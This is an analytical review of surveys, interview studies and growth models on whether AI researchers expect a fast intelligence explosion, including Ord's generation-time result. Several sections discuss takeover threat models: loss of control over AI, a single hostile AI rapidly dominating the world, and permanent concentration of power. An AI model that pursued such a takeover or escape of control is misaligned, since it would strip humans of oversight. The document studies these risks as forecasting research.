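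The error can also go in the opposite direction. Yudkowsky expects that an AI could become vastly superhuman inside one project before the rest of the economy changes much. A respondent who agreed with him might give a low number for faster global technological progress and a high one for superintelligence. Because AI Impacts asked each person only one of the three questions, nobody can check whether individual respondents held this combination of views.

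A question about the two years after HLMI could also miss much of the takeoff. HLMI requires machines to beat people at every task, including surgery and wiring a house, whereas a self-improvement loop needs only machines that are good at AI research. If the loop began earlier, much of the takeoff could be over by the time HLMI arrived.

The respondents' other answers suggest that they did not think of it this way. In 2016 the combined forecast was a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years. But other respondents, asked when machines could take over the job of AI researcher, gave median answers of 80 years if they had studied in Europe, 109 if in Asia and 124 if in North America. The 2023 respondents also expected HLMI to arrive before machines could take over that job. Taken literally, these forecasts are inconsistent, because machines that do every task better than people can do AI research.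 Respondents may have judged a whole occupation more cautiously than a list of tasks. Still, someone who expects machines to replace AI researchers only decades after HLMI has little reason to expect a self-improvement loop within two years of HLMI.

AI Impacts has not asked in its surveys whether a hard takeoff would settle who or what controls the future. Its closest questions are about permanent disaster. In 2023, 661 people estimated the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and their median was 10 percent. Such an outcome would be settled, but the question doesn't mention speed or cover futures in which one company, one government or a benevolent AI ends up permanently in charge. The median was only 5 percent for a broader question about extinction or disempowerment from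 AI advances of any kind. Loss of control is one way AI advances could cause disaster, so the broader figure should be at least as high. Different people answered the two questions, but the mismatch is still a reason not to rely too heavily on either number.

An older poll came closer to the question of control. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists that the AI researcher Donald Michie published in 1973. One question was about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered it called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming". Michie's account is very brief and does not link the risk to how fast machines would improve.

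### The conference-goers

Müller and Bostrom's survey from 2012 and 2013 is smaller and older than the AI Impacts series, but it includes people who come much closer to being "singularity researchers". One of its four groups had attended two conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI) and its risks in Oxford in December 2012. The other three were attendees of a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the 100 most cited living authors in AI.

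The survey defined HLMI as a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person, which is a lower bar than AI Impacts' definition. Respondents assumed that such a machine would exist at some point, and estimated the chance that machine intelligence would "greatly" surpass every human in most professions within two years of that point and within thirty.

| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median, within 2 years | Median, within 30 years |
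|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 65% | 15% | 90% |
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference | 43 of 88 | 49% | 10% | 60% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 10% | 5% | 55% |
| 100 most cited authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 5% | 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 31% | 10% | 75% |

The AGI group was nearly certain that superintelligence would follow within thirty years, but at least half of its members put the chance of its arriving within two years at 15 percent or less. This is the most direct evidence available on whether singularity researchers expect a fast takeoff, and it contradicts the claim that they do. The group had a high response rate, and most of its members did not think a fast takeoff likely, even though they had travelled to a conference about general AI or its risks. Müller and Bostrom summarise the result for all four groups as a low probability of a fast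 takeoff and a significant probability of superintelligence within thirty years.

The belief still has some basis. The AGI group's two-year figure was three times that of the most cited authors, so interest in the subject seems to go with expecting a faster takeoff. Across all respondents, the mean for two years was 19 percent and the median was 10 percent, so some people gave much higher numbers than the rest. Someone who met mainly that minority, at a workshop or in an online forum, could easily conclude that everyone in the field expected a hard takeoff.

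These figures are hard to compare with AI Impacts' results because the questions were worded differently. Going from a typical worker's level to far above every human requires more progress than starting from AI Impacts' HLMI, which already outperforms people at everything, so one would expect lower probabilities for the same two years. The medians are still close. The most cited authors gave 5 and 50 percent, and the machine-learning researchers in the 2016 AI Impacts survey gave 10 and 50 percent.

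An earlier conference poll adds little about the speed of takeoff. For *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011), Sandberg and Bostrom conducted an informal paper survey of participants at a machine intelligence conference in January 2011, and 35 people (41 percent) replied. *When will we get our robot overlords?* (2011), a blog post about the results, reports median dates for human-level machine intelligence of 2028 (10 percent chance), 2050 (50 percent) and 2150 (90 percent). Müller and Bostrom also cite the poll only for its dates.

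### Who answers and who refuses

People who consider the topic misguided may not reply to surveys about it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the 2011 conference on the theory of AI, refused to take part in Müller and Bostrom's survey. He told them that even formulating such a questionnaire was "biased" and "a waste of time". If many others declined for the same reasons, the true medians for a fast takeoff would be lower than the published ones.

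Müller and Bostrom tried to measure this bias by personally emailing 28 of the people who had not replied and pressing them to answer, and three did. Their dates for HLMI did not suggest that the majority who had not replied expected it later, but three answers cannot establish much, and the comparison covered only dates. The survey also favoured some people Müller and Bostrom knew, since the two had organised or hosted the conferences from which two of the four groups were drawn.

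AI Impacts has done more to limit selection bias. Katja Grace, who leads its survey series, responds to critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, so most people could not have known that the survey included questions about extinction or an intelligence explosion. About 95 percent of those who answered at least one question in 2023 reached the end. Grace thinks AI safety researchers were probably more likely than others to take part, but were too few to affect the results much. Only about 10 percent of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines.

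Her best check looks only at people who had given those impacts little or no thought. Their median probability of human extinction or a similar disaster was 5 percent, the same as everyone else's. This is good evidence that worried people did not skew that figure, but the *FAQ* does not repeat the check for the questions on an intelligence explosion. The check also cannot rule out that the 85 percent who never replied differ in some way nobody measured. In 2023, researchers with more than 1,000 citations were only 69 percent as likely to take part as the average person contacted, although seniority made little difference to views on extinction.

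The response rate is therefore a weakness, but only a very large bias would reverse the main finding. For most of the people AI Impacts contacted to believe in a fast takeoff, the non-respondents would have to hold almost the opposite view to the respondents. Dreyfus's reply suggests that at least some non-respondents lean against that belief.

### The respondents' forecasting record

Researchers have often been wrong about AI. Grace and colleagues report that in 2023 respondents' combined forecast gave AI even odds of being able to solve long-standing mathematical problems, such as the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems, by about 2050. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of one of the prize problems, the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI model, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous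 problem*, November 2026). The next day, the communities behind the proof-checking language Lean and its library Mathlib certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

A forecast of even odds by 2050 leaves some room for earlier success, and Alpöge, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), describes guiding the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end. Still, the proof came about three years into a 27-year forecast, which is a large error. Respondents had also expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve such a problem, so they thought advanced mathematics would be one of the last things machines mastered. The 2016 group had put the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, about 34 years away and research-level mathematics 43 years away.

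Researchers have been too hopeful about some abilities and far too cautious about others, so moving all their forecasts earlier would not correct them. The 2016 respondents expected robots to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant within about six years, but in 2023 a new group of respondents was still forecasting when this would happen. Of the 18 tasks in both surveys, the 2023 respondents gave later dates for 15.

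Researchers' dates also depend on how the question is worded. In 2023 AI Impacts asked half of the respondents how many years it would take for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to reach a given probability, and the other half how probable HLMI would be after a given number of years. The first wording produced even odds after 17 years and the second after 34. Asking about the automation of all occupations instead of all tasks moved the combined forecast from 2047 to 2116. AI Impacts did not vary the wording of the intelligence explosion questions like this, but there is no reason to think those answers are less sensitive to wording.

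This record makes researchers' belief that a hard takeoff is unlikely weaker evidence that it is unlikely. The same caution would apply if they had all called it certain. The record doesn't show that they are wrong about takeoff speed, because a person can misjudge how soon AI will reach human level and still be right about how fast it will improve afterwards.

The answers about speed have also been stable. Between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, the combined forecast for HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047, but the medians on an intelligence explosion did not change. The only difference from 2016 was that the median for vastly superhuman AI within thirty years had risen from 50 to 60 percent. Researchers may have a settled view that new AI systems gave them no reason to revise. Or many of them may never have thought much about the question and picked a round number that sounded cautious.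 The surveys cannot distinguish between these explanations, but if the second is right, the medians are a poor guide to what the same people would say after thinking about it for a day.

The newest published answers in the series date from October 2023, before AI wrote most of the code at the leading companies. Grace says AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024 and that its results are "coming soon", but there are no known published results. More recent interviews, from 2025, reached far fewer people.

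## Interviews and forecasts from people close to the question

AI Impacts mostly polled researchers who had no special reason to think about takeoff speeds. The term "singularity researchers" better describes people who publish on self-improvement, forecast AI progress or work on AI safety, and if most of any group expects a hard takeoff, it is probably one of these. Such people have been questioned in several small studies since 2020. They take recursive self-improvement seriously, and many consider it dangerous. But none of the studies found a majority that expects a hard takeoff, partly because hardly any included a direct question about one.

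### Twenty-five interviews about automated AI research

The most detailed evidence comes from Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They invited 182 researchers to talk about AI that does AI research, and in August and September 2025 they interviewed the 25 who agreed. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four used to. Nine were academics, and the other five worked for nonprofits, a startup or other technology companies. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. One of the 14 core questions was whether the person expected an intelligence explosion.

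Twenty of the 25 specialists called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at programming, then takes over parts of research under human direction, and finally runs whole research projects alone.

The interviewees agree much less about what happens next. Sixteen transcripts contain doubts about explosive growth. Eleven interviewees named computing power as a possible limit, though some saw it as an engineering problem that more investment would solve. Five named data. Fifteen distinguished between having a research idea and carrying it out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. One doctoral student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, that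 experts with decades of experience struggle to tell which is which, and that AI models tend to learn what is typical in their data. Two interviewees thought AI would have little trouble producing ideas but would struggle to reject the bad ones.

In *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, a later article about the interviews, Field (2026) says the disagreement over recursive self-improvement is about the word "recursive". His interviewees accepted that AI can improve AI development but disagreed about whether the improvements would compound into a runaway process, and how soon.

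Of the 25 interviewees, 20 called automated research a severe risk and 16 expressed doubt about explosive growth, so at least 11 must have done both. The two views are compatible, since someone who puts the chance of an explosion at 15 percent may well think that nothing in AI is more urgent. Many interviewees also worried about things that don't require an explosion. Eighteen thought that automated research would make other AI risks worse, and 17 feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. That second fear could come true without a hard takeoff, because even a takeoff lasting five years could be too fast for a legislature that needs six to pass a law.

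Some of the 16 doubters may have expected an explosion on balance, because Field counted a transcript if the person voiced scepticism at any point. The paper does not tally answers to the direct question. The nearest figure, from Field's article, concerns the earlier question of whether the loop can start. Of the 21 people who took a clear position, 12 expected current trends in scaling up AI to continue until it can match human AI researchers. Someone can hold that view and still expect a slow takeoff.

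### How "all but two" changed its meaning

Semafor reported, based on these interviews, that all but two of 25 experts said automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion. The paper doesn't support that. Field and colleagues wrote that all but two were comfortable "discussing, or at least speculating" about an explosion as if it were the natural consequence of automating AI research. The two exceptions disliked the term "intelligence explosion". An interviewee could have discussed the scenario without believing it, or disliked the term while still believing an explosion would happen.

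Semafor's version would be nearly right if it referred to the two people who dismissed recursive self-improvement altogether.

Field's own article also states the finding about control more strongly than the paper does. In the paper, six interviewees raised concentration of power as a concern. One of them, a former researcher at a leading company, was particularly worried that the first to automate AI research would gain permanent control over the future of AI development. In the article, Field writes that six interviewees "expected" a winner-take-all dynamic. The paper's wording is safer because people often worry about things they don't expect.

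Six of 25 is a small minority, but more would probably have agreed if asked. Field asked about risks in general, with no set question about who would end up in control, so the six are those who raised the subject themselves. Permanent control over AI development is also narrower than control over the future as a whole, although it might well lead to that.

### Why company researchers are less sceptical

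Researchers at the leading companies mostly thought the route to automated AI research was clear. Academics were more divided, and more of them thought automation would take a conceptual breakthrough. The company researchers all reported regular discussions of recursive improvement at work, but one doctoral student doubted that most AI researchers even think about it. That doubt supports the suspicion that many of AI Impacts' respondents had no considered view.

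Field's interviewees offered three explanations. People who believe in the technology are more likely to join the companies. Once there, they watch AI pass one supposed limit after another. The companies also need investors, which gives them a reason to exaggerate. Academics face pressure in the other direction. One said that anyone who raises the subject at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

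If company researchers believe in rapid self-improvement because they have seen more, outsiders should move towards their view, but if they already believed in it when they were hired, their agreement adds little to the arguments that persuaded them. The interviews cannot separate these effects, and the groups were so small that interviewing two or three different people could have blurred the contrast. There were also exceptions. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a doctoral student, while a company researcher expected change to be gradual and visible.

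Field reports that 1,224 company employees have since signed a 2026 statement warning that their companies "could be close to automating AI research". This is good evidence that the belief is common inside the companies, although a petition counts only people who agree. The quoted warning is about how soon automation might come, and it doesn't commit the signers to believing in a hard takeoff.

The interviewees also disagreed about whether outsiders would get to use the best research models. Of the 20 with a clear view, half expected companies to keep such models to themselves, four expected public release, and the rest gave mixed answers. Those who expected secrecy argued that releasing a model helps competitors and that companies may earn more by using scarce computing power for research than for serving customers. Secrecy would make it more plausible that one project pulls ahead in private,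 as in Yudkowsky's scenario, though several companies could keep their models secret without any of them pulling ahead.

### How far to trust the counts

Field and colleagues found seven interviewees through a literature search for terms such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", eight through relevant conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. Some of those contacts came from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that also funded the study. Field also sought dissenters, and asked interviewees to suggest people who disagreed with them. This non-random recruitment is a sensible way to collect arguments, but it makes the proportions hard to interpret, because a sample chosen to include both believers and sceptics will be split whatever researchers as a whole think.

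The counts also depend on how each hour-long interview was classified. Field identified the recurring themes alone, so no second reader checked them. For the charts, including the one on how serious the risk is, the team gave Claude one anonymised transcript at a time and had it classify the person's position, with "unsure" as an option. The results can change a good deal with the definition. According to the paper's abstract, 17 of 25 people expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced systems for internal use, but the body of the paper puts only ten in that category. The figures of 20, 16 and 11 are therefore best read as approximate.

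Field and colleagues mention two earlier interview studies, with eight and five participants, that dealt mainly with bottlenecks and forecasts of AI's abilities. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cites research based on interviews with AI researchers, which estimates that progress could become two to 20 times faster. A year's progress would then take six months at the low end of the range and less than three weeks at the high end. The range is wide enough that advocates of a soft or a hard takeoff could cite it.

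### The chance of a threefold speed-up

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, asked for probabilities instead. It ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, and published the results in August 2025. The participants were eight experts in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting world events.

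The main question was whether AI would progress as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024, which would be a threefold acceleration. METR measured progress in "effective compute", which treats better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. For example, if a new model uses twice as much computing power as an old one, and its algorithms need half as much to reach the same performance, effective compute has risen fourfold.

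The experts' median was 20 percent and the superforecasters' was 8 percent. A hard takeoff before 2029 would almost certainly involve more than a tripling of the pace of progress, so a consistent forecaster must give it a lower probability. At triple the old pace, a year's progress takes four months, which is much slower than going from human-level to vastly superhuman AI in one summer.

The forecasters may have given such low figures because they doubted AI would be able to do research by 2029, or because they doubted it would speed things up much. METR's follow-up questions help to distinguish the two. When participants were asked to assume that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median rose to 18 percent, while the experts' hardly moved, at 20.5 percent. But when asked to assume that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace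 human researchers, the experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not. Some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. Much of the experts' doubt therefore seems to have been about whether full automation would come by 2029.

The two groups were much further apart on the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, such as world energy consumption doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18 percent for each event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 percent. The gap remained even when both groups were asked to assume that AI progress had sped up threefold or tenfold. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, and expected it to change energy use massively. The superforecasters pointed to physical and technical barriers and to human intervention.

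The pilot's questions are more useful than its percentages. With eight experts, the median is the midpoint between the fourth and fifth answers, so replacing one participant could move it a long way. METR warns that the group is not representative of AI experts and that answers to several questions differed by several orders of magnitude. Only one of the eight had a doctorate in computer science.

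### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute also regularly surveys a much larger panel of AI scientists, people in the industry, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the vast majority of the panel's early forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The institute's summaries of later waves include no direct question about takeoff speed, but some of the answers narrow down what the panel could believe about it.

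The Forecasting Research Institute designed the fourth wave of its survey, in November and December 2025, around the idea that AI-driven AI research might cause an explosion in capabilities, and asked about warning signs. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted the best AI would solve 14 percent of the problems on a hard programming benchmark in 2026, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed, about five years ahead of that forecast. One reader pointed out that the benchmark had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, so the error is less dramatic than it sounds. But experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on three other benchmarks in the institute's earlier work.

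The same experts expected the value per employee of top AI companies to rise by about 40 percent by the end of 2030, and to reach a little over twice its 2025 level by 2040. Growth at that rate is hard to reconcile with a belief that AI will have undergone runaway self-improvement by then.

In the eighth wave, in April and May 2026, panellists forecast how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale. Level 8 is for technologies like electricity, level 9 for those like agriculture, and level 10 for changes comparable to the rise of humans. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, experts on average gave a 35 percent chance to level 8, 24 percent to level 9 and 11 percent to level 10. A hard takeoff would surely belong at level 10, so the average expert can give it no more than about an 11 percent chance by 2040.

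As in the METR pilot, however, some of that doubt is about timing. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, a 25 percent chance that this would happen by 2039. Multiplying the two gives about 20 percent. If a level 10 change requires AGI, experts seem to give AGI arriving by 2040 about an even chance of mattering as much as the rise of humans. This calculation is rough because it combines an average with medians, and a change that large could still take ten years. But the low figure for 2040 does not show that experts are confident AGI would have only modest effects.

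The timing forecasts look too cautious. METR measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete with 80 percent success, based on how long the tasks take human experts. When the survey wave opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model, more than four-fifths of the predicted rise. A panel that keeps underestimating progress may be underestimating acceleration too. But Christiano's gradual view also predicts rapid gains well before AI can do research alone.

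The ninth wave, which closed on 10 June 2026, covered catastrophes. In one scenario, rapid progress lets AI match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that, in this scenario, the median expert put the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period at 1 percent by 2030, 5 percent by 2050 and 10 percent by 2100. With slow progress, the figures were 0.08, 1 and 2 percent. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because society has less time to adapt, and some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective measures first.

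Experts also gave roughly a one in four chance that, with rapid progress, two more of the world's ten largest economies would turn authoritarian by 2040. So they expect even very rapid progress to leave much undecided. This can't be inferred from the catastrophe question alone, because the future could be settled without anybody being killed. The rapid scenario also doesn't specify how fast AI would improve after reaching the level of the best humans by 2030.

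### AI safety specialists

AI safety specialists have the strongest reputation for believing in foom. In August 2020, 75 of the 135 prominent AI safety and governance researchers invited to take an online survey answered it. Assuming that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control over the future, they estimated how likely it was that each of several scenarios had been the cause. In the classic scenario, a single AI with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world. The others were a takeover by many influence-seeking AIs, AIs pursuing easily measured goals that people don't really care about, war, deliberate misuse, and "other".

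The classic scenario is unusually close to the full claim, because it combines a rapid rise with a settled outcome. Its median share was between 10 and 12.5 percent, as were those of the other four named scenarios, while "other" had a median of 20 percent. About three-quarters of respondents gave the classic scenario 20 percent or less, and 69 percent had lowered their estimate of it since entering the field. They may have lowered it because other dangers came to seem more likely, without changing their minds about takeoff speed. The question also excluded hard takeoffs that end well. But in 2020, at least, most of these specialists did not think that a single AI rapidly pulling ahead was the likeliest route to disaster.

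A more recent survey covers 59 people who attended the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, and agreed to share their answers. In February 2026 their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent, with answers ranging from 5 to 95 percent. The survey did not cover takeoff speed. On average, they wanted slightly less effort to go into preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, and 43 of the 59 wanted more to go into preventing people from using AI to seize power. Many of them evidently take seriously the possibility that either an AI or a human ends up permanently in charge.

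Selection is a serious problem here. The attendees' median date for AGI was 2033, while the expert panel's was 2050, even though the summit's definition was harder to meet in one respect because it included physical jobs. People who think AGI is decades away are less likely to make a career of preventing an AI catastrophe, and less likely to be invited if they do. One critic of the survey complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a certain outlook, and had circulated memos promoting some of the priorities they then asked about. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos, but this doesn't address the complaint about who was invited.

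Many forecasters have since revised their timelines in response to a METR report on progress inside Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz writes on thezvi that Christiano now thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months and wants development to pause. Mowshowitz himself puts the chance that superintelligence able to fully automate AI research will arrive in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent, lower than the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. He also worries that some people are overreacting. A new survey of safety specialists would probably give earlier dates than the last one, but it is hard to guess how much earlier from a handful of prominent people who made news by changing their minds.

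### What each sample implies for "most"

| Sample | What "most" can fairly describe | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Field and colleagues' 25 interviewees | Most call automated AI research a severe risk, and most voiced some doubt about explosive growth | How many expect an explosion on balance |
| METR's eight forecasting experts | At least half gave a threefold acceleration before 2029 a chance of 20 percent or less | What a larger group would have answered |
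| The institute's expert panel | At least half expect AGI in 2050 or later, if it comes this century | How fast they think AI would improve after AGI |
| 75 safety and governance researchers, 2020 | About three-quarters gave a rapid takeover by one AI at most a 20 percent share of catastrophes | How likely they thought a hard takeoff that ends well |
| 59 safety leaders, 2026 | At least half put extinction or permanent disempowerment this century at 25 percent or less | Anything about takeoff speed |

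The biggest gap in the evidence is the views of staff at the leading AI companies, which matter most if these people really have seen more than everyone else. The seven current employees Field interviewed are too few to represent them, and people may hesitate to contradict their employer in public. Field has proposed that the US government run a standing programme of anonymous interviews with researchers at the top companies. If the interviewers chose researchers at random and asked how long the step from human-level to far superhuman AI would take, they could learn what most of them believe.

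## Mathematical models of self-improvement

Anyone who builds a mathematical model of self-improvement has to state how much harder each improvement is to find than the last, and how much better AI becomes at finding it. A model can therefore show what would have to be true for self-improvement to speed up. A forecaster, by contrast, can put the chance of a hard takeoff at 10 percent without explaining how self-improvement would work.

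### When a feedback loop accelerates

Most recent models adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain technological growth. Let A be the level of AI software, measured for instance by how little computing power developers need to reach a fixed standard. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, put the gain from better algorithms between 2019 and 2026 at a factor of 700, judged by the cost of training a model that predicts text as well as OpenAI's GPT-2. If R is research effort, and we leave out a constant that sets the units, the equation is:

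dA/dt = A^φ R^λ

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how the pace of progress changes when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is below 1, they partly duplicate one another's work, so doubling their number less than doubles the pace.

The exponent φ (phi) describes how past progress affects further progress. If φ is 1, a team of fixed size improves the software by the same percentage every year. If φ is 0, the team adds the same absolute amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage of the total. If φ is negative, the absolute amount added each year also shrinks.

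Any φ below 1 can therefore represent ideas getting harder to find. Researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, and they can make each one only once. Tadepalli (2026) gives two examples of easy gains that AI developers have already made in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data. According to economic research that Cunningham and colleagues cite, φ is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to computer chips, and steady progress has required more and more research.

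Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. Substituting A for R gives dA/dt = A^(φ+λ). The percentage growth rate rises over time if φ + λ is above 1, stays constant if it equals 1, and falls if it is below 1.

As long as φ is below 1, the same condition can be written with a single number, the returns to research:

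r = λ/(1−φ)

The parameter r is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. If r is 2, doubling all the research ever done makes the software four times as good. Growth accelerates only if r is above 1, because each doubling of the software then provides more than enough extra research to produce the next one. In Yudkowsky's 1996 calculation, every doubling takes the same amount of work, so φ is 1 and r is infinite. If each doubling takes three times as much work as the one before, r is about 0.63 and progress slows. Cunningham and colleagues use this condition to criticise Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow from machines that design better machines. It might not follow if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose quickly enough.

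### Five doublings

If λ is 1 and the first doubling of the software takes six months, the first five doublings take the following times:

| | r = 0.5 (φ = −1) | r = 1 (φ = 0) | r = 2 (φ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 12 | 6 | 4.2 |
| Third | 24 | 6 | 3 |
| Fourth | 48 | 6 | 2.1 |
| Fifth | 96 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Total | 186 months | 30 months | about 17 months |

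When r is 2, each doubling takes about 71 percent as long as the one before, and the endless series of doublings adds up to about 20.5 months. At that point A is infinite. The equation breaks down there, since some limit that it leaves out must take over before anything becomes infinite.

r determines whether growth speeds up or slows down, but not how fast it is. If the first doubling took six years instead of six months, five doublings would take about 17 years even with an r of 2. If the first doubling took one day, five doublings would take only 31 days with an r of 0.5, even though progress was slowing. An r above 1 is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a hard takeoff.

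It is also unclear how many doublings separate human-level AI from far superhuman AI. In the simplest version of the model, five doublings mean 32 times as many AI researchers on the same chips, each no more intelligent than before. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord calls this a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards it as something like a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

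### Fast growth with and without an asymptote

Under exponential growth, the doubling time stays the same. Under faster-than-exponential growth, it keeps getting shorter. It is tempting to assume that a quantity whose doubling time keeps shrinking must become infinite at some finite date, so that its graph climbs towards a vertical line, or asymptote. In the standard equation this is always true. If φ + λ is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if it is even slightly higher, there is an asymptote. (Ord uses the letter r for φ + λ, which crosses 1 at the same point as the r used here.)

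Ord shows that this depends on the choice of equation. If dA/dt = A log A, the percentage growth rate rises for ever, but A is still finite at every date. The time A takes to reach infinity is the sum of the times taken by each small gain along the way. That sum is finite if dA/dt = A^1.5, but it grows without limit if dA/dt = A log A. The second equation could apply if each AI researcher's productivity rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of researchers. Kurzweil, who popularised the singularity, preferred this equation because he could not see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge, so he doubted that there would be a singularity in the mathematical sense.

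Ord concedes that when growth is continuous, only a narrow range of equations behaves like this. The range is much wider in models that include the time each round of improvement takes.

### Ord's result on generation time

In the standard equation, every tiny improvement immediately starts contributing to the next one. In practice, developers must design, train and test a system before it can help develop its successor. Ord compares this process to audio feedback between a microphone and a speaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to travel between them. In AI development, each step may last months or years.

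The example with an r of 2 has no asymptote, at 20.5 months or any later date, if a new AI can take over the research only every six months and each AI's ability stays fixed until its successor arrives. Only a finite number of these six-month rounds can happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. Growth is still faster than exponential, because each round multiplies the software's quality by a larger factor than the last. The software is about 13 times as good as at the start after 24 months, 40 times after 30, 187 times after 36 and about 1,700 times after 42.

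Ord proves that when improvement comes in rounds, capability reaches an asymptote if and only if two conditions both hold. First, the generation times of all the rounds must add up to a finite total. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes fit infinitely many steps into a finite time. Second, capability must grow without bound as the rounds continue.

For example, if the first round takes six months and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into a year. If the nth round instead takes 6/n months, the rounds take 6, 3, 2, 1.5 and 1.2 months and continue to approach zero, but their total grows without limit. Even an AI that improved by an astronomically larger factor in every round would never reach an asymptote on that schedule. If the times shrank slightly faster, in proportion to 1/n^1.01, their total would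 be finite, and an AI could reach an asymptote even if it gained less in each round than in the last. How quickly the rounds shorten therefore matters more than how much the AI improves in each one.

The loop in Yudkowsky's calculation, which Ord traces to a 1985 paper by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, meets the Zeno condition because its doubling times keep halving. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times in a real loop can get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines takes decades, and developing a better method for the main phase of training takes months. An AI can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but these improvements probably run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. Any minimum time for training or testing, even a day, rules out an asymptote.

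A minimum time per round of improvement does not rule out a hard takeoff. If each round took a week and doubled capability, the AI would be about a thousand times more capable after ten weeks. If each round took six months, the same gain would take five years. The theorem applies to both cases, so it excludes infinite capability in a finite time but does not determine how fast takeoff would be. Ord warns that a tenfold speed-up of research could be dangerous even with no further acceleration.

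He thinks one plausible path has several phases. At first, human researchers improve AI at a steady exponential rate. As AI takes over their work, the time between generations falls towards the minimum that machine speed allows, and growth is faster than exponential. Once generation times reach that minimum, growth becomes exponential again but much faster than before, and finally it levels off near some limit. This path assumes that each round improves AI by a roughly constant percentage. If the percentage gain kept rising, growth could stay faster than exponential even after generation times stopped falling.

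### Forethought's case for a software explosion

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, has published several models in which growth does accelerate. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider what would happen if AI could do every task in AI software research and the stock of chips then stayed fixed. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so they estimate that the chips that trained a leading model in 2025 could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies. They expected this number to reach many millions within a few years. They roughly estimate that this much extra labour might shorten the doubling time of AI software from about six months to one or two.

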